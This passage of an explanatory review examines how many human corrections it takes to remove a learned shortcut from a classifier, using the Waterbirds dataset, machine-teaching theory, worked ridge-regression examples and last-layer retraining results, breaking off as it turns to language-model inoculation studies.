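# How many human corrections it takes to remove a learned shortcut

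## Shortcuts, corrections and what removal means

A model that learns from examples often picks up a cue that accompanies the right answer but doesn't define it, which researchers call shortcut learning. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them and then fail on a cow at the beach. People can try to correct this with further examples, labels or instructions aimed at the shortcut. Published answers on how many corrections it takes to remove a shortcut differ widely, partly because researchers count different things and partly because they define removal differently.

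The running example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study the problem under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

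*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists the sizes of the four resulting groups in the training set. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on correcting classifiers without group labels, lists their sizes in the test set.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Answer from background alone | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
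| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right | 642 |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures right, or 95.0%. It gets all 240 pictures in the two rare groups wrong. It would again score about 95% on a fresh sample in the same proportions, so an ordinary test would not expose it. Sagawa and colleagues therefore spread each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds in the test set, where the rule gets exactly half the pictures right.

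The background is a shortcut because it predicts the label in training but does not define it, and it can fail in use. The bird is the core feature, which defines the label. A group is all the examples that share a label and a shortcut value. Worst-group accuracy, the usual measure of reliance on a shortcut, is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. In the original experiments, the fully trained network reached 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in the training set, and 60.0% on its worst group.

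A correction is one unit of human feedback on a model. For Waterbirds it could be a new labelled picture, a judgement that one answer is better than another, a picture with its background swapped, an outline marking the bird, or a written rule. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives such a rule to Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both pictures and text, by instructing it in the prompt to ignore the background. A counterexample is a picture in which the background points to the wrong answer and the bird to the right one, such as a gull in a bamboo forest. Counterexamples matter because the 3,498 pictures of landbirds on land fit both the rule based on the bird and the rule based on the background, so more of them would not separate the two.

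Waterbirds is a convenient test case, but LaBonte and colleagues note that some of its labels are wrong. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best correction method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on another dataset, NICO++. The number of corrections needed on Waterbirds may not apply to other shortcuts.

Shortcuts also occur in newer networks and outside bird pictures. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, report that fine-tuning language models for a task often adds shortcuts along with the knowledge the task needs. *SpurLens* (2025) tested several models that handle both images and text on Waterbirds, without training them on it, and all of them did worse when the background did not match the bird. The paper cautions that some of the errors may occur simply because the pasted-together pictures look unlike anything such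 models normally receive.

### Why training settles on the background

An image classifier of this kind is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that turns pixels into a score for each label. The calculations use millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program runs labelled pictures through the network and computes a loss, a number that is high when the wrong labels get high scores. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the training set is called an epoch.

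Few people start training from random weights. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained on a large collection of photographs called ImageNet, and trained it further on Waterbirds. Training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset is called fine-tuning.

Everything in the network before its final step serves to boil a picture down to a list of features, 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50. Some of them track the bird and some the background. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that on Waterbirds this sum comes apart neatly. To a good approximation,

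score = (contribution of the bird) + (contribution of the background),

where a positive score means "waterbird". Reliance on the shortcut is then the size of the second term. They also found that networks which fail on the rare groups still carry good bird features, which is why last-layer retraining, a refit of the final weights alone, can repair much of the damage. The fault need not always sit at the end of the network, though. In the networks that *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) took apart, the earlier layers did most of the work of encoding the shortcut, and the later layers lost the core feature.

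At the start of training the scores are close to chance, and every picture pushes on the last layer's weights about equally hard. The background term grows so large because 4,555 pictures push towards using the background and only 240 push against it, a ratio of 19 to 1. The background is also an easier cue than the bird. The bird agrees with the label in every picture, but birds vary in species, pose and size, while water and forest differ in colour and texture across the whole frame. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested the pull of easy cues directly in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* by adding to photographs small boxes whose position gave away the label. Networks trained on photographs where the box almost always matched the label learned to use only the box.

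On Waterbirds, the network learned the background shortcut before it learned the exceptions. After one epoch, its accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, almost what it would get from the background alone. After 300 epochs, it classified every training picture correctly, including all 240 exceptions, but it still misclassified 40% of new pictures from the worst group. Much of what it had learned about the exceptions applied only to those 240 pictures.

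Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain this with a simplified linear model, in which training tends towards the solution that memorises the fewest examples. Using the background leaves 240 pictures to memorise, so training favours the background if the bird features get more than 240 pictures wrong. An experiment in the original Waterbirds paper fits this account. With a penalty on large weights heavy enough to stop the network memorising, average accuracy stayed at 95.7% and worst-group accuracy dropped to 21.3%.

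Learning a shortcut is not a failure by the standard of the training objective. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a class of simple models, there is a trade-off between reliance on the cue and error on data like the training set, so some reliance can improve the score. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with a toy case. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons always in the other two corners. The network learned the positions. A person would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the intended answer, so that information has to come from outside the training set.

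### Finding, correcting and checking

Removing a shortcut involves discovering that the model uses it, supplying corrections and checking the result. Published counts often mix these three kinds of work. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, separates them into discovery, correction and audit, and requires that the audit use data that played no part in the discovery.

Finding the shortcut takes no work on Waterbirds, because the dataset's creators put it there deliberately. Outside the laboratory, finding it can be the hardest part of removing it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but poorly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. As *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out, group labels already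 specify which correlation a model should avoid. A method that uses these labels therefore depends on someone having already found the shortcut, and the number of labels does not include that work.

Corrections come in different units that can't readily be converted into one another. The original method of Sagawa and colleagues requires a background label for each of the 4,795 training pictures. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* uses 287 masks in which people marked, patch by patch, where the bird is. LaBonte and colleagues request as few as 20 labels beyond the training set. The 20 labels and the 287 masks can't be usefully compared by number alone, because a mask takes more work than a one-word label and gives more information.

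The figure of 20 also leaves out the group labels that LaBonte and colleagues say they use to choose among versions of the model. They set aside half the validation set, some 600 pictures, for this. They report that the method still works with 1% of those labels, so the omission matters much less in their case. But according to Kirichenko and colleagues, virtually all methods in this literature tune their settings on group-labelled data, including those that train without it.

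Checking whether a shortcut is gone takes many examples of the rare cases, because accuracy measured on only a few is imprecise. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 pictures. If it had the same proportions as the training set, about 14 would show waterbirds on land, and one error would change the measured accuracy on them by 7 points. The dataset's makers composed extra pictures of the rare kinds, which gave them 133 waterbirds on land for validation and 642 for the test. They could do this only because they controlled how the pictures were made, whereas with ordinary data someone has to find the rare cases.

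### Three meanings of removal

The most common claim of success is that the errors stop on known cases, as measured by worst-group accuracy on a test set with the rare groups well represented. In Alavi's recent runs on Waterbirds, standard training reached 74.1% and last-layer retraining 92.2%. These scores should be compared with that of a network that could not learn the shortcut, rather than with 100%, because some birds are hard to tell apart on any background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained such a network on a version of the data in which the background carried no information, and its worst-group accuracy was 91.9%. By this measure, the shortcut can be effectively removed.

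A stricter requirement is that the model no longer respond to the cue. A model can reach 100% worst-group accuracy and still fail this requirement. Suppose its score is the sum of two terms. A clearly visible bird contributes 3 points and the background contributes 1, with waterbirds and water raising the score and landbirds and land lowering it. The model classifies all four groups correctly because the bird outweighs the background. Now suppose reeds hide half of a waterbird, so that it contributes only 0.5. On water the score is 1.5 and the answer is right, but on land it is −0.5 and the answer is wrong, so the background still decides the answer when the bird is hard to see.

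Lubana and colleagues turn this demand into a definition. A model is invariant to a cue if altering the cue does not raise its loss:

L(original pictures) = average of L(pictures with the cue set at random).

They found that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, where the cue no longer predicts the label, can fail to bring this about.

Another way to test whether a network responds to the background is to delete it, but the results conflict. In *ExMap*, deleting the background cut the average accuracy of a network corrected by last-layer retraining from 94.6% to 64.7%, and that of an uncorrected network from 98.1% to 44.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues put the birds on plain grey and found that even uncorrected networks scored about 94% on the kind of bird they classified less accurately. *ExMap* cites their procedure as its model, so a difference in design does not easily explain the gap. Part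 of the problem may be that a blank background is also an unfamiliar input, which can affect the score. Kirichenko and colleagues raise this worry about a different dataset, in which blanking half the picture could itself suggest one of the two labels. Swapping one real background for another and checking whether the answer changes avoids this problem.

In the strictest sense, removal means that the reliance does not return. Last-layer retraining leaves the background features in place and changes only the weights on them, so a later round of training on skewed pictures could raise those weights again. Fine-tuning the whole network may also leave the features largely intact. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) studied models trained on artificial tasks such as counting symbols, and found that fine-tuning often added a thin "wrapper"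 over an existing ability, which could still be recovered. If corrections to a shortcut work the same way, a model could pass both of the other tests today and fail them after its next update, so a test for this kind of removal has to include further training.

Researchers hold five views on how many corrections it takes to remove a shortcut. The first, from the theory of machine teaching, is that a teacher who knows both the right rule and how the learner learns may need only a handful of well-chosen examples. The second is that a few hundred ordinary labelled examples are enough, because the network has already learned the core feature and only gives it the wrong weight. The third is that the number falls sharply when people also mark which feature caused the error. The fourth is that which errors people correct matters more than how many they correct. The fifth is that corrections remove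 only the shortcuts they vary, so even a large number aimed at the background will not remove a shortcut based on a watermark.

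## The fewest corrections a perfect teacher would need

The lowest estimates of how many corrections are needed come from machine teaching, the theory of how a teacher who already knows the right rule should choose examples for a learner. The teacher starts with the desired model, called the target, and looks for the smallest set of examples from which a given learning algorithm will produce it. This reverses ordinary machine learning, which starts with a training set and looks for a good model. Any set of examples that leads the learner to the target is called a teaching set.

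Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, describes the teacher as "almost omnipotent". The teacher knows the target, the rules the learner can consider, and how the learner will react to any data. Its only restriction is that it must teach through examples rather than write the target into the learner directly.

A teacher who already knows the target may still need examples to convey it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can tell rock types apart but can teach the skill only by showing students rocks. Similarly, a person correcting a bird classifier knows that it should rely on the bird and not the background, but can't express that as values for millions of weights.

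### A learner that keeps every consistent rule

The standard measure of how many examples a teacher needs comes from *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992). The learner starts with a list of possible rules and crosses out any rule that disagrees with an example. A teaching set is a set of examples that leaves only the target rule on the list. The target's teaching dimension is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a whole class of rules is that of its hardest rule to teach.

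*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates this with the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Each rule has a threshold and answers "yes" to numbers at or above it and "no" to numbers below it. There are eleven such rules, from threshold 1 (always yes) to threshold 11 (always no). To teach threshold 9, the teacher shows that 8 is a no and 9 is a yes. The first example rules out thresholds 1 to 8, and the second rules out 10 and 11. No single example rules out both groups, so the teaching dimension is 2. Thresholds 1 and 11 need only one example each, because all the other thresholds lie on one side of them.

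A learner needs far fewer examples with a perfect teacher than with other ways of learning. Zhu and his co-authors compare three ways of learning on a continuous version of the task, where the threshold can be any number between 0 and 1 and the learner must find it to within 0.001.

| Where the examples come from | Error after n examples | Examples needed for an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Passive learning: random points with their labels | about 1/n | about 1,000 |
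| Active learning: the learner picks points and asks for their labels | about 1/2ⁿ | about 10 |
| Teaching: a teacher who knows the threshold picks the points | as small as the teacher likes, with n = 2 | 2 |

Random points lie about 1/n apart, and the threshold could be anywhere in the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". An active learner halves that gap with each label by asking about its midpoint. A teacher puts one point just below the threshold and one just above. The teacher needs 2 labels rather than 1,000 only because it already knows the threshold, and the count leaves out whatever it took to learn that. People who correct a model can likewise label random pictures, label pictures an algorithm selects, or choose the pictures themselves.

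Goldman and Kearns require a teaching set to work for every learner that is consistent with the examples. This stops the teacher and the learner from agreeing on a code, such as using the fifth item to stand for the fifth rule whatever its label. But the requirement can greatly increase the number of examples needed. Suppose one rule labels every item "yes", and each of the others labels all but one item "yes". To teach the rule without exceptions, the teacher has to show every item, because each example eliminates only one rival. Without that rule on the list, one example is enough to teach any of the others. A network that can memorise individual pictures can learn rival rules of this kind, since it can treat almost any picture as an exception.

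In more recent theory, the teacher and learner can coordinate but cannot use such codes. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) proves that, for any class of finite functions, the smallest teaching sets under that condition never need more examples than the class's VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of items that the class's rules can label in every possible way, and it also governs how many random examples a learner needs. The VC dimension is 1 for the class with one exception per rule, so the large number of examples needed there came from having to satisfy every consistent learner.

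If a learner on Waterbirds considers only two rules, "go by the bird" and "go by the background", this kind of theory gives a count of one, because a single counterexample eliminates the background rule. Yet the network relied on the background despite the 240 counterexamples in its training set, because training adjusts weights rather than eliminating rules. A useful count therefore has to be based on how the learner chooses its weights.

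### Why one or two examples can fix thousands of weights

A learner that keeps every rule consistent with the examples can't learn an exact threshold on a continuous line from any finite set of them. Infinitely many thresholds fit between a "no" example and a "yes" example, however close together the teacher places them. But a support vector machine, a standard method that puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, needs only two examples. The teacher places one on each side of the threshold, at equal distances, and the learner picks the midpoint. This works because the support vector machine chooses one of the rules that fit the data, and the teacher knows how it chooses.

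Liu and Zhu extend teaching dimension to learners of this kind. Their learners compute a weighted sum of features, like the last layer of an image classifier, and choose the weights w that minimise

(sum of the losses on the examples) + (λ/2) × ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The second term is the regularizer, a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The three methods they analyse differ in the loss. Ridge regression uses the squared difference between the score and a numerical label. A support vector machine adds a loss for any example that isn't on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin. Logistic regression uses a smoother loss that shrinks as the example moves further onto the correct side.

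Their results are below, where ⌈ ⌉ means "round up". An offset is a constant, exempt from the penalty, that some models add to the score.

| What the learner must end up with | Ridge regression | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, no offset | 1 | ⌈λ‖w‖²⌉ | ⌈λ‖w‖² / 0.2785⌉ |
| Exact weights and offset | 2 | 2⌈λ‖w‖² / 2⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w‖² / 0.557⌉ |
| Right boundary, no offset | – | 1 | 1 |
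| Right boundary, with offset | – | 2 | 2 |

Rounding may make the two longer formulas in the second row too high by one. The number of features does not appear in the table. To teach a boundary in any number of dimensions, the teacher needs only two points, placed so that the boundary crosses the line between them at its midpoint and at a right angle.

The penalty makes this possible. Each example constrains the weights in one direction and leaves them free in all the others. Without a penalty, a learner with 2,048 weights, one for each feature in a ResNet-50, would need at least 2,048 examples to narrow the solutions to one. The penalty sets the weights to zero in every direction the examples leave free, because any other value would raise the penalty without improving the fit. The teacher therefore needs to supply an example only for the direction in which the target lies.

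The penalty can also increase the number of examples the teacher needs. Liu and Zhu liken it to a prior belief, and a stronger one takes more examples to overcome. If λ is 1 and the squared weights of the target add up to 5, a support vector machine without an offset needs five copies of the same example to reach the exact weights, and logistic regression needs 18. Ridge regression still needs only one, because its labels can be any number and a more extreme label moves the weights further. The other two methods allow only two labels, and an example has little or no effect on the weights once the model classifies it correctly by a comfortable margin. If only the boundary matters, the teacher can aim for a scaled-down copy of the target weights, which gives the same classifications and is close enough to zero to reach with one or two examples.

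### Removing a shortcut from a ridge learner

One simple model of fine-tuning has the penalty pull the weights towards their current values instead of towards zero. The rest of the theory stays the same, except that the required change in the weights replaces the target.

Take a ridge learner with two features. The core feature is 1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 if there is no bird. The shortcut feature is 1 for a normal water background and −1 for a normal land background, with larger values for more pronounced scenery. The score is

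score = c × (core feature) + s × (shortcut feature).

At present c is 1 and s is 2, so the background counts twice as much as the bird. The target keeps c at 1 and brings s down to 0. With a penalty strength of 1, the learner chooses c and s to minimise

½ × (sum of (score − label)²) + ½(c − 1)² + ½(s − 2)².

As in last-layer retraining, the features stay fixed and only their weights change.

The weights have to change by 0 and −2. For that change, Liu and Zhu's recipe for ridge regression gives a single example with core feature 0, shortcut feature −2 and label 1. It amounts to a picture of an empty landscape, twice as land-like as usual, with the label of a waterbird. The score of this example is −2s, so the part of the sum that depends on s is

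½(−2s − 1)² + ½(s − 2)².

Its slope is 5s, which is zero only at s = 0, so one correction removes the shortcut completely. The core weight stays at 1 because the core feature is 0 in this example.

The label of 1 is false, because the target's score for this picture is 1 × 0 + 0 × (−2) = 0. The teacher gives 1 to cancel the penalty's pull back towards 2. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a "lying" teacher, who may attach any label to an example, from an "honest" one, who must use the label the target would give. No finite number of honest examples can remove this shortcut completely, because once the learner reaches the target, every honest example has an error of zero and stops pulling, while the penalty still pulls towards the old weights.

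With the true label of 0, n copies of the example leave a shortcut weight of

s = 2 / (1 + 4n).

One copy reduces the weight from 2 to 0.4, which is 20% of its original value. Ten copies leave 2.4%, 24 leave 1.03% and 25 leave 0.99%. An honest teacher therefore needs 25 corrections to get below 1%, while a lying teacher needs one.

The figure of 25 depends heavily on the set-up. In general, the share of the shortcut that remains is

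λ / (λ + sum of the squared shortcut values in the corrections).

Getting below 1% takes three copies with a penalty of 0.1 and 248 with a penalty of 10. A single picture with a shortcut value of −10, if one existed, would do as much as 25 pictures with a value of −2. The same shortcut, with the same weight, can therefore take 1, 3, 25 or 248 corrections, depending on the penalty and the available inputs and labels.

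These examples contain no bird, but most real corrections would. If the corrector supplies only gulls on land, each example has core feature 1, shortcut feature −1 and true label 1. After n copies, the shortcut weight is (2n + 2)/(2n + 1). As n grows, this weight falls from 2 towards 1 and the core weight rises from 1 towards 2. The score for these gulls therefore approaches the correct value, 2 − 1 = 1, while the shortcut keeps more than half of its original weight. Adding landbirds on water doesn't help, because their features and label are those of the gulls with the signs reversed, so they impose the same condition, c − s = 1.

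Showing the gull on water as well helps. That picture also has the label 1 and requires c + s = 1, and only the target satisfies both conditions. After n such pairs the shortcut weight is 2/(1 + 2n), so getting it below 1% of its starting value takes 50 pairs, or 100 pictures. For this learner, counterexamples remove the shortcut only when combined with ordinary examples that show what stays the same when the background changes.

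### What a human corrector lacks

The single false label works only if the teacher knows the learner exactly. If the teacher designs the example for a penalty of 1 but the true penalty is 2, the shortcut weight ends up at 0.33, a sixth of its original value. If the true penalty is 0.5, the weight ends up at −0.22, and a water background counts against a waterbird. The 25 correctly labeled copies are much safer, because they leave about 2% of the shortcut with a penalty of 2 and can't overshoot even if the teacher is wrong about the penalty.

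Zhu and colleagues point out that if the teacher doesn't know the strength of the penalty, no finite set of examples can teach a ridge learner the exact target. They suggest that the teacher alternate between teaching and testing, and estimate the penalty from the learner's predictions. A person correcting a large network knows even less, since they usually don't know the current weights, and the effect of each correction depends on training settings that someone else may have chosen.

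Some gaps in the teacher's knowledge of the learner do more damage than others. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) analyse a learner that gives each possible rule a score and multiplies it by 1 − η, where η acts as a learning rate, whenever an example contradicts the rule. If the teacher misjudges the starting scores by up to 20% in either direction, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times what the teacher planned. If the teacher misjudges the learning rate, the final error can be one half or more, which is no better than tossing a coin.

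A teacher who believes that η is 0.5 will expect ten counterexamples to cut the background rule's score to about a thousandth of its starting value. If η is really 0.1, ten counterexamples leave 35% of the score, and it takes 66 to reach a thousandth. Devidze and colleagues found that teaching failed in practice mainly because the teacher misjudged when to stop. They propose measuring the learner's real progress during teaching, which requires checks in addition to the corrections.

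The learner may also misread the examples. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) considers a learner that sometimes makes mistakes when checking whether a rule fits an example. A learner that works by eliminating rules could then permanently eliminate the right one. The paper argues that more frequent mistakes call for larger teaching sets, and tests the effect of such mistakes on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI language model. The task was to say which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides a given number. In the simpler version, exactly one of the five divided it, so a single number was a complete teaching set.

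Telle and colleagues had separately measured how often the model made mistakes about each number's divisors. When taught with a number on which it rarely made mistakes, the model answered wrongly less than 10% of the time, and often never. With the other numbers, the error rate was often over 50% and sometimes 100%, although in theory each was just as good a teaching set. The researchers chose a small model because stronger ones make almost no mistakes on this task. Their result matters most where the learner finds the core feature hard to recognise, as with a half-hidden bird.

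Human correctors also usually have to choose from existing pictures, whereas the theory behind the table lets the teacher construct any input. Even the honest version of the ridge example is hard to apply to Waterbirds. Photographs of empty landscapes are easy to find, but neither of the dataset's two labels means "no bird". Choosing well from a fixed collection is also hard. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to the classic problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible, which no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case. Repeatedly choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals gives a set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

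In experiments, people teach with far more examples than the theoretical minimum. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a robot which everyday objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of the objects in a line from least to most graspable, so the task became teaching a threshold. In theory, a teacher should show the two objects on either side of the threshold, but nobody started with them. Twenty people began with the most graspable object and six with the least graspable, and they used about eight examples on average and as many as 15.

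Their strategy makes more sense if the learner might be using the wrong feature. Two boundary examples are recommended for a learner that already knows graspability is what matters and only has to find the threshold. Khan and colleagues analyse a learner that may use any one of many features and picks at random among the rules that fit the examples so far. Two objects near the boundary leave very few rules based on graspability and many based on irrelevant features, so the learner will probably pick a wrong feature. Two extreme objects leave far more rules based on graspability, and most of those are at least roughly right. A model with a shortcut is by definition using the wrong feature, so the count of two for finding a threshold underestimates how many corrections it needs.

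Instructions help people teach, but only partly. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) had 160 people teach a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one, defined by a few of its 8 or 16 features. When two of 16 features define an angry face, the smallest teaching set has four examples. The first is any angry face, and the second is another angry face with all 14 irrelevant features reversed, which shows that none of them matters. The last two each differ from an angry face in one relevant feature.

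Without guidance, 17 of 80 participants gave the robot enough information to identify the rule, and one of them used the smallest possible set. With step-by-step instructions based on the best strategy, 41 of 80 succeeded and 17 used the smallest set. The screen listed every feature and highlighted the relevant ones, and the software filled in the correct label for each face. A person correcting an image classifier would lack this help.

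## The case that a few hundred examples are enough

A corrector who can't work out the ideal teaching set may not need it, because the network may already have learned most of what it needs. If a network trained on Waterbirds has good bird features and only weighs them wrongly, a few hundred pictures in which the background doesn't predict the type of bird should be enough to correct the weights.

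A simple calculation shows what such pictures do. Suppose the bird always adds 1 point to the score of the right answer, and the background adds s points to whichever answer it usually accompanies. The right answer then leads by 1 + s in an ordinary picture and by 1 − s in a counterexample. If counterexamples make up a share q of the pictures, the average loss in logistic regression is

(1 − q) × log(1 + e^(−(1 + s))) + q × log(1 + e^(−(1 − s))).

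In the Waterbirds training set, the share of counterexamples, q, is 5%, and the loss is lowest when the background contributes s = 2.2 points or so. The bird contributes only 1 point, so the background outweighs it by about 1.2 points in every counterexample and the model gets them all wrong. If q were 50% and the bird still contributed 1 point, the loss would be lowest at s = 0, because relying on the background would raise the loss on one half of the pictures more than it lowered it on the other.

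### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting. They first train a ResNet-50 on the 4,795 training pictures in the ordinary way, without group labels. They then discard its last layer, run the 1,199 validation pictures through the network, and save the 2,048 features that the remaining layers compute for each picture. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

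The researchers then balance the groups. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on each background, 467 landbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water. They keep all the waterbirds and draw 133 landbirds at random from each background, which makes 532 pictures. They fit a new last layer to these pictures by logistic regression, with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps when there are almost four times as many weights as pictures. They repeat the fit on ten random draws and average the resulting weights.

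Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for the original method of Sagawa and colleagues. Average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on data with those proportions. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was only 87.7%. The method also improved much worse networks. One version of the original training left worst-group accuracy at 24.1%, and a new last layer raised it to 88.0%.

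The paper puts the number of examples at about 500, the size of each fit, but balancing the groups requires background labels for all 1,199 pictures. Over ten random draws, about 1,170 of these pictures should enter at least one fit. The 1,199 labels are still only a quarter of the 4,795 background labels that the method of Sagawa and colleagues needs.

The best evidence that the network has already learned features of the birds comes from a version of the experiment in which Kirichenko and colleagues removed all 240 counterexamples from the original training. Worst-group accuracy dropped to 31.9%. They then refitted the last layer on balanced draws from the full training set, with 56 pictures from each group, or 224 in all, and worst-group accuracy rose to 89.9%. Ordinary training on the same 4,795 pictures, with the counterexamples included from the start, gave 74.9%, so the counterexamples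 helped far more when the researchers saved them for the last layer.

Memorisation helps explain why refitting the last layer works better on held-out pictures than on ones the network has already trained on. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) trained a network on 70% of the Waterbirds training set and held out the rest. The network correctly classified all 38 pictures of waterbirds on land that it had trained on, but only 8 of the 18 it had not seen. A memorised picture already has a loss close to zero, so it barely changes the weights in a refit. Its features may also differ from those of a new picture of the same kind. Refitting the last layer on the held-out pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 75.2% when pictures from the first stage were reused. Kirichenko and colleagues found a much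 smaller gap, 92.9% against 90.2%, so its size depends on how the refit is done.

Retraining the last two layers gave the same worst-group accuracy as retraining the last layer alone, 93.1% in this set of runs. Training every layer from scratch on the balanced set gave 35.6%. A network can learn how to weigh its existing features from a few hundred pictures, but it needs far more to learn the features themselves.

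### How few labels will do

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how far they could cut the number of group labels. They refitted the last layer with a method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% with 20% of the Waterbirds validation set, 88.2% with 10%, and 87.8% with 5%, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training. Five percent is about 60 pictures, and only 7 of them show waterbirds on land.

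To use fewer labels, the researchers chose their settings by checking accuracy on the same 60 pictures they used for fitting, and relied on a heavy penalty to prevent memorisation. They still used the bird labels of the whole validation set to choose which version of the underlying network to correct. In a separate run with 18 pictures of waterbirds on land, discarding most of the common pictures lowered worst-group accuracy only from 88.9% to 87.6%, so this accuracy seems to depend mostly on the rare pictures.

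LaBonte and colleagues tried refitting the last layer without group labels. Their simplest method uses 600 validation pictures and shows the layer the two kinds of bird equally often, whatever the background. This reached 92.6% on Waterbirds, as good as their version with group labels. But the Waterbirds validation set already spreads each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds, so balancing the birds also balances the groups. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is a harder test. The task is to tell whether a person is blond, gender is the shortcut, and blond men make up about 1% of the pictures. The same method reached 73.7% on CelebA, against 87.0% with group labels.

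Their second method selects pictures before anyone labels them. It compares the finished network with a copy saved early in training and selects the pictures on which their predictions differ most. People label only those pictures, which are then used to fine-tune the last layer. The two copies usually rely on the shortcut to different degrees, so their predictions tend to differ most on counterexamples. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. The figure of 20 labels comes from this method, though the number varies by dataset. The selection mattered little on Waterbirds, where pictures chosen at random gave 91.1%, since half the pictures in that validation set are counterexamples.

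The first few counterexamples bring most of the improvement. LaBonte and colleagues varied how many of the examples used in the refit came from the worst groups, while keeping the total constant. On average over four datasets, the first quarter of these worst-group examples produced 67% of the gain in worst-group accuracy. There seems to be a minimum, though, as results on Waterbirds became erratic with fewer than ten worst-group images.

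### The price of a counterexample

LaBonte and colleagues reported a result suggesting that even these few counterexamples might be unnecessary. They held back 5% of an ordinary, skewed training set and refit the last layer on it, balancing only the classes. Although the held-back part was just as skewed as the rest, this beat ordinary training on all the data on three of four datasets, by up to 17 points of worst-group accuracy. They called it a "free lunch" and did not determine why it worked.

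In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no support for the cause they first suspected, a side effect of long training in which the features of all pictures in a class bunch together. They then varied the ratio of rare to common examples separately in the two stages, from 1 in 20 up to equal numbers, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Refitting the last layer clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and there was no real gain when both were equally skewed. They attribute the earlier gains mainly to class balancing, which had made some of the comparison networks worse, and to the balanced validation set of Waterbirds.

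The small counts above leave out the work of finding rare pictures. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. Someone drawing pictures at random from it would have to look through about 600 to find 7 of them, and about 11,400 to find the 133 that Kirichenko and colleagues used. The count of 60 corrections applies to a collection in which people have already made the rare cases common. Selecting pictures by disagreement reduces the number that people must label, but the pool must still contain the rare pictures.

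### Counterexamples for language models

Natural language processing researchers had reached a similar view before last-layer retraining became popular. Much of their work concerns natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), Liu, Schwartz and Smith took models that failed on specially written challenge sets, fine-tuned them on a small number of the challenge examples, and retested them on both the challenge set and the original task.

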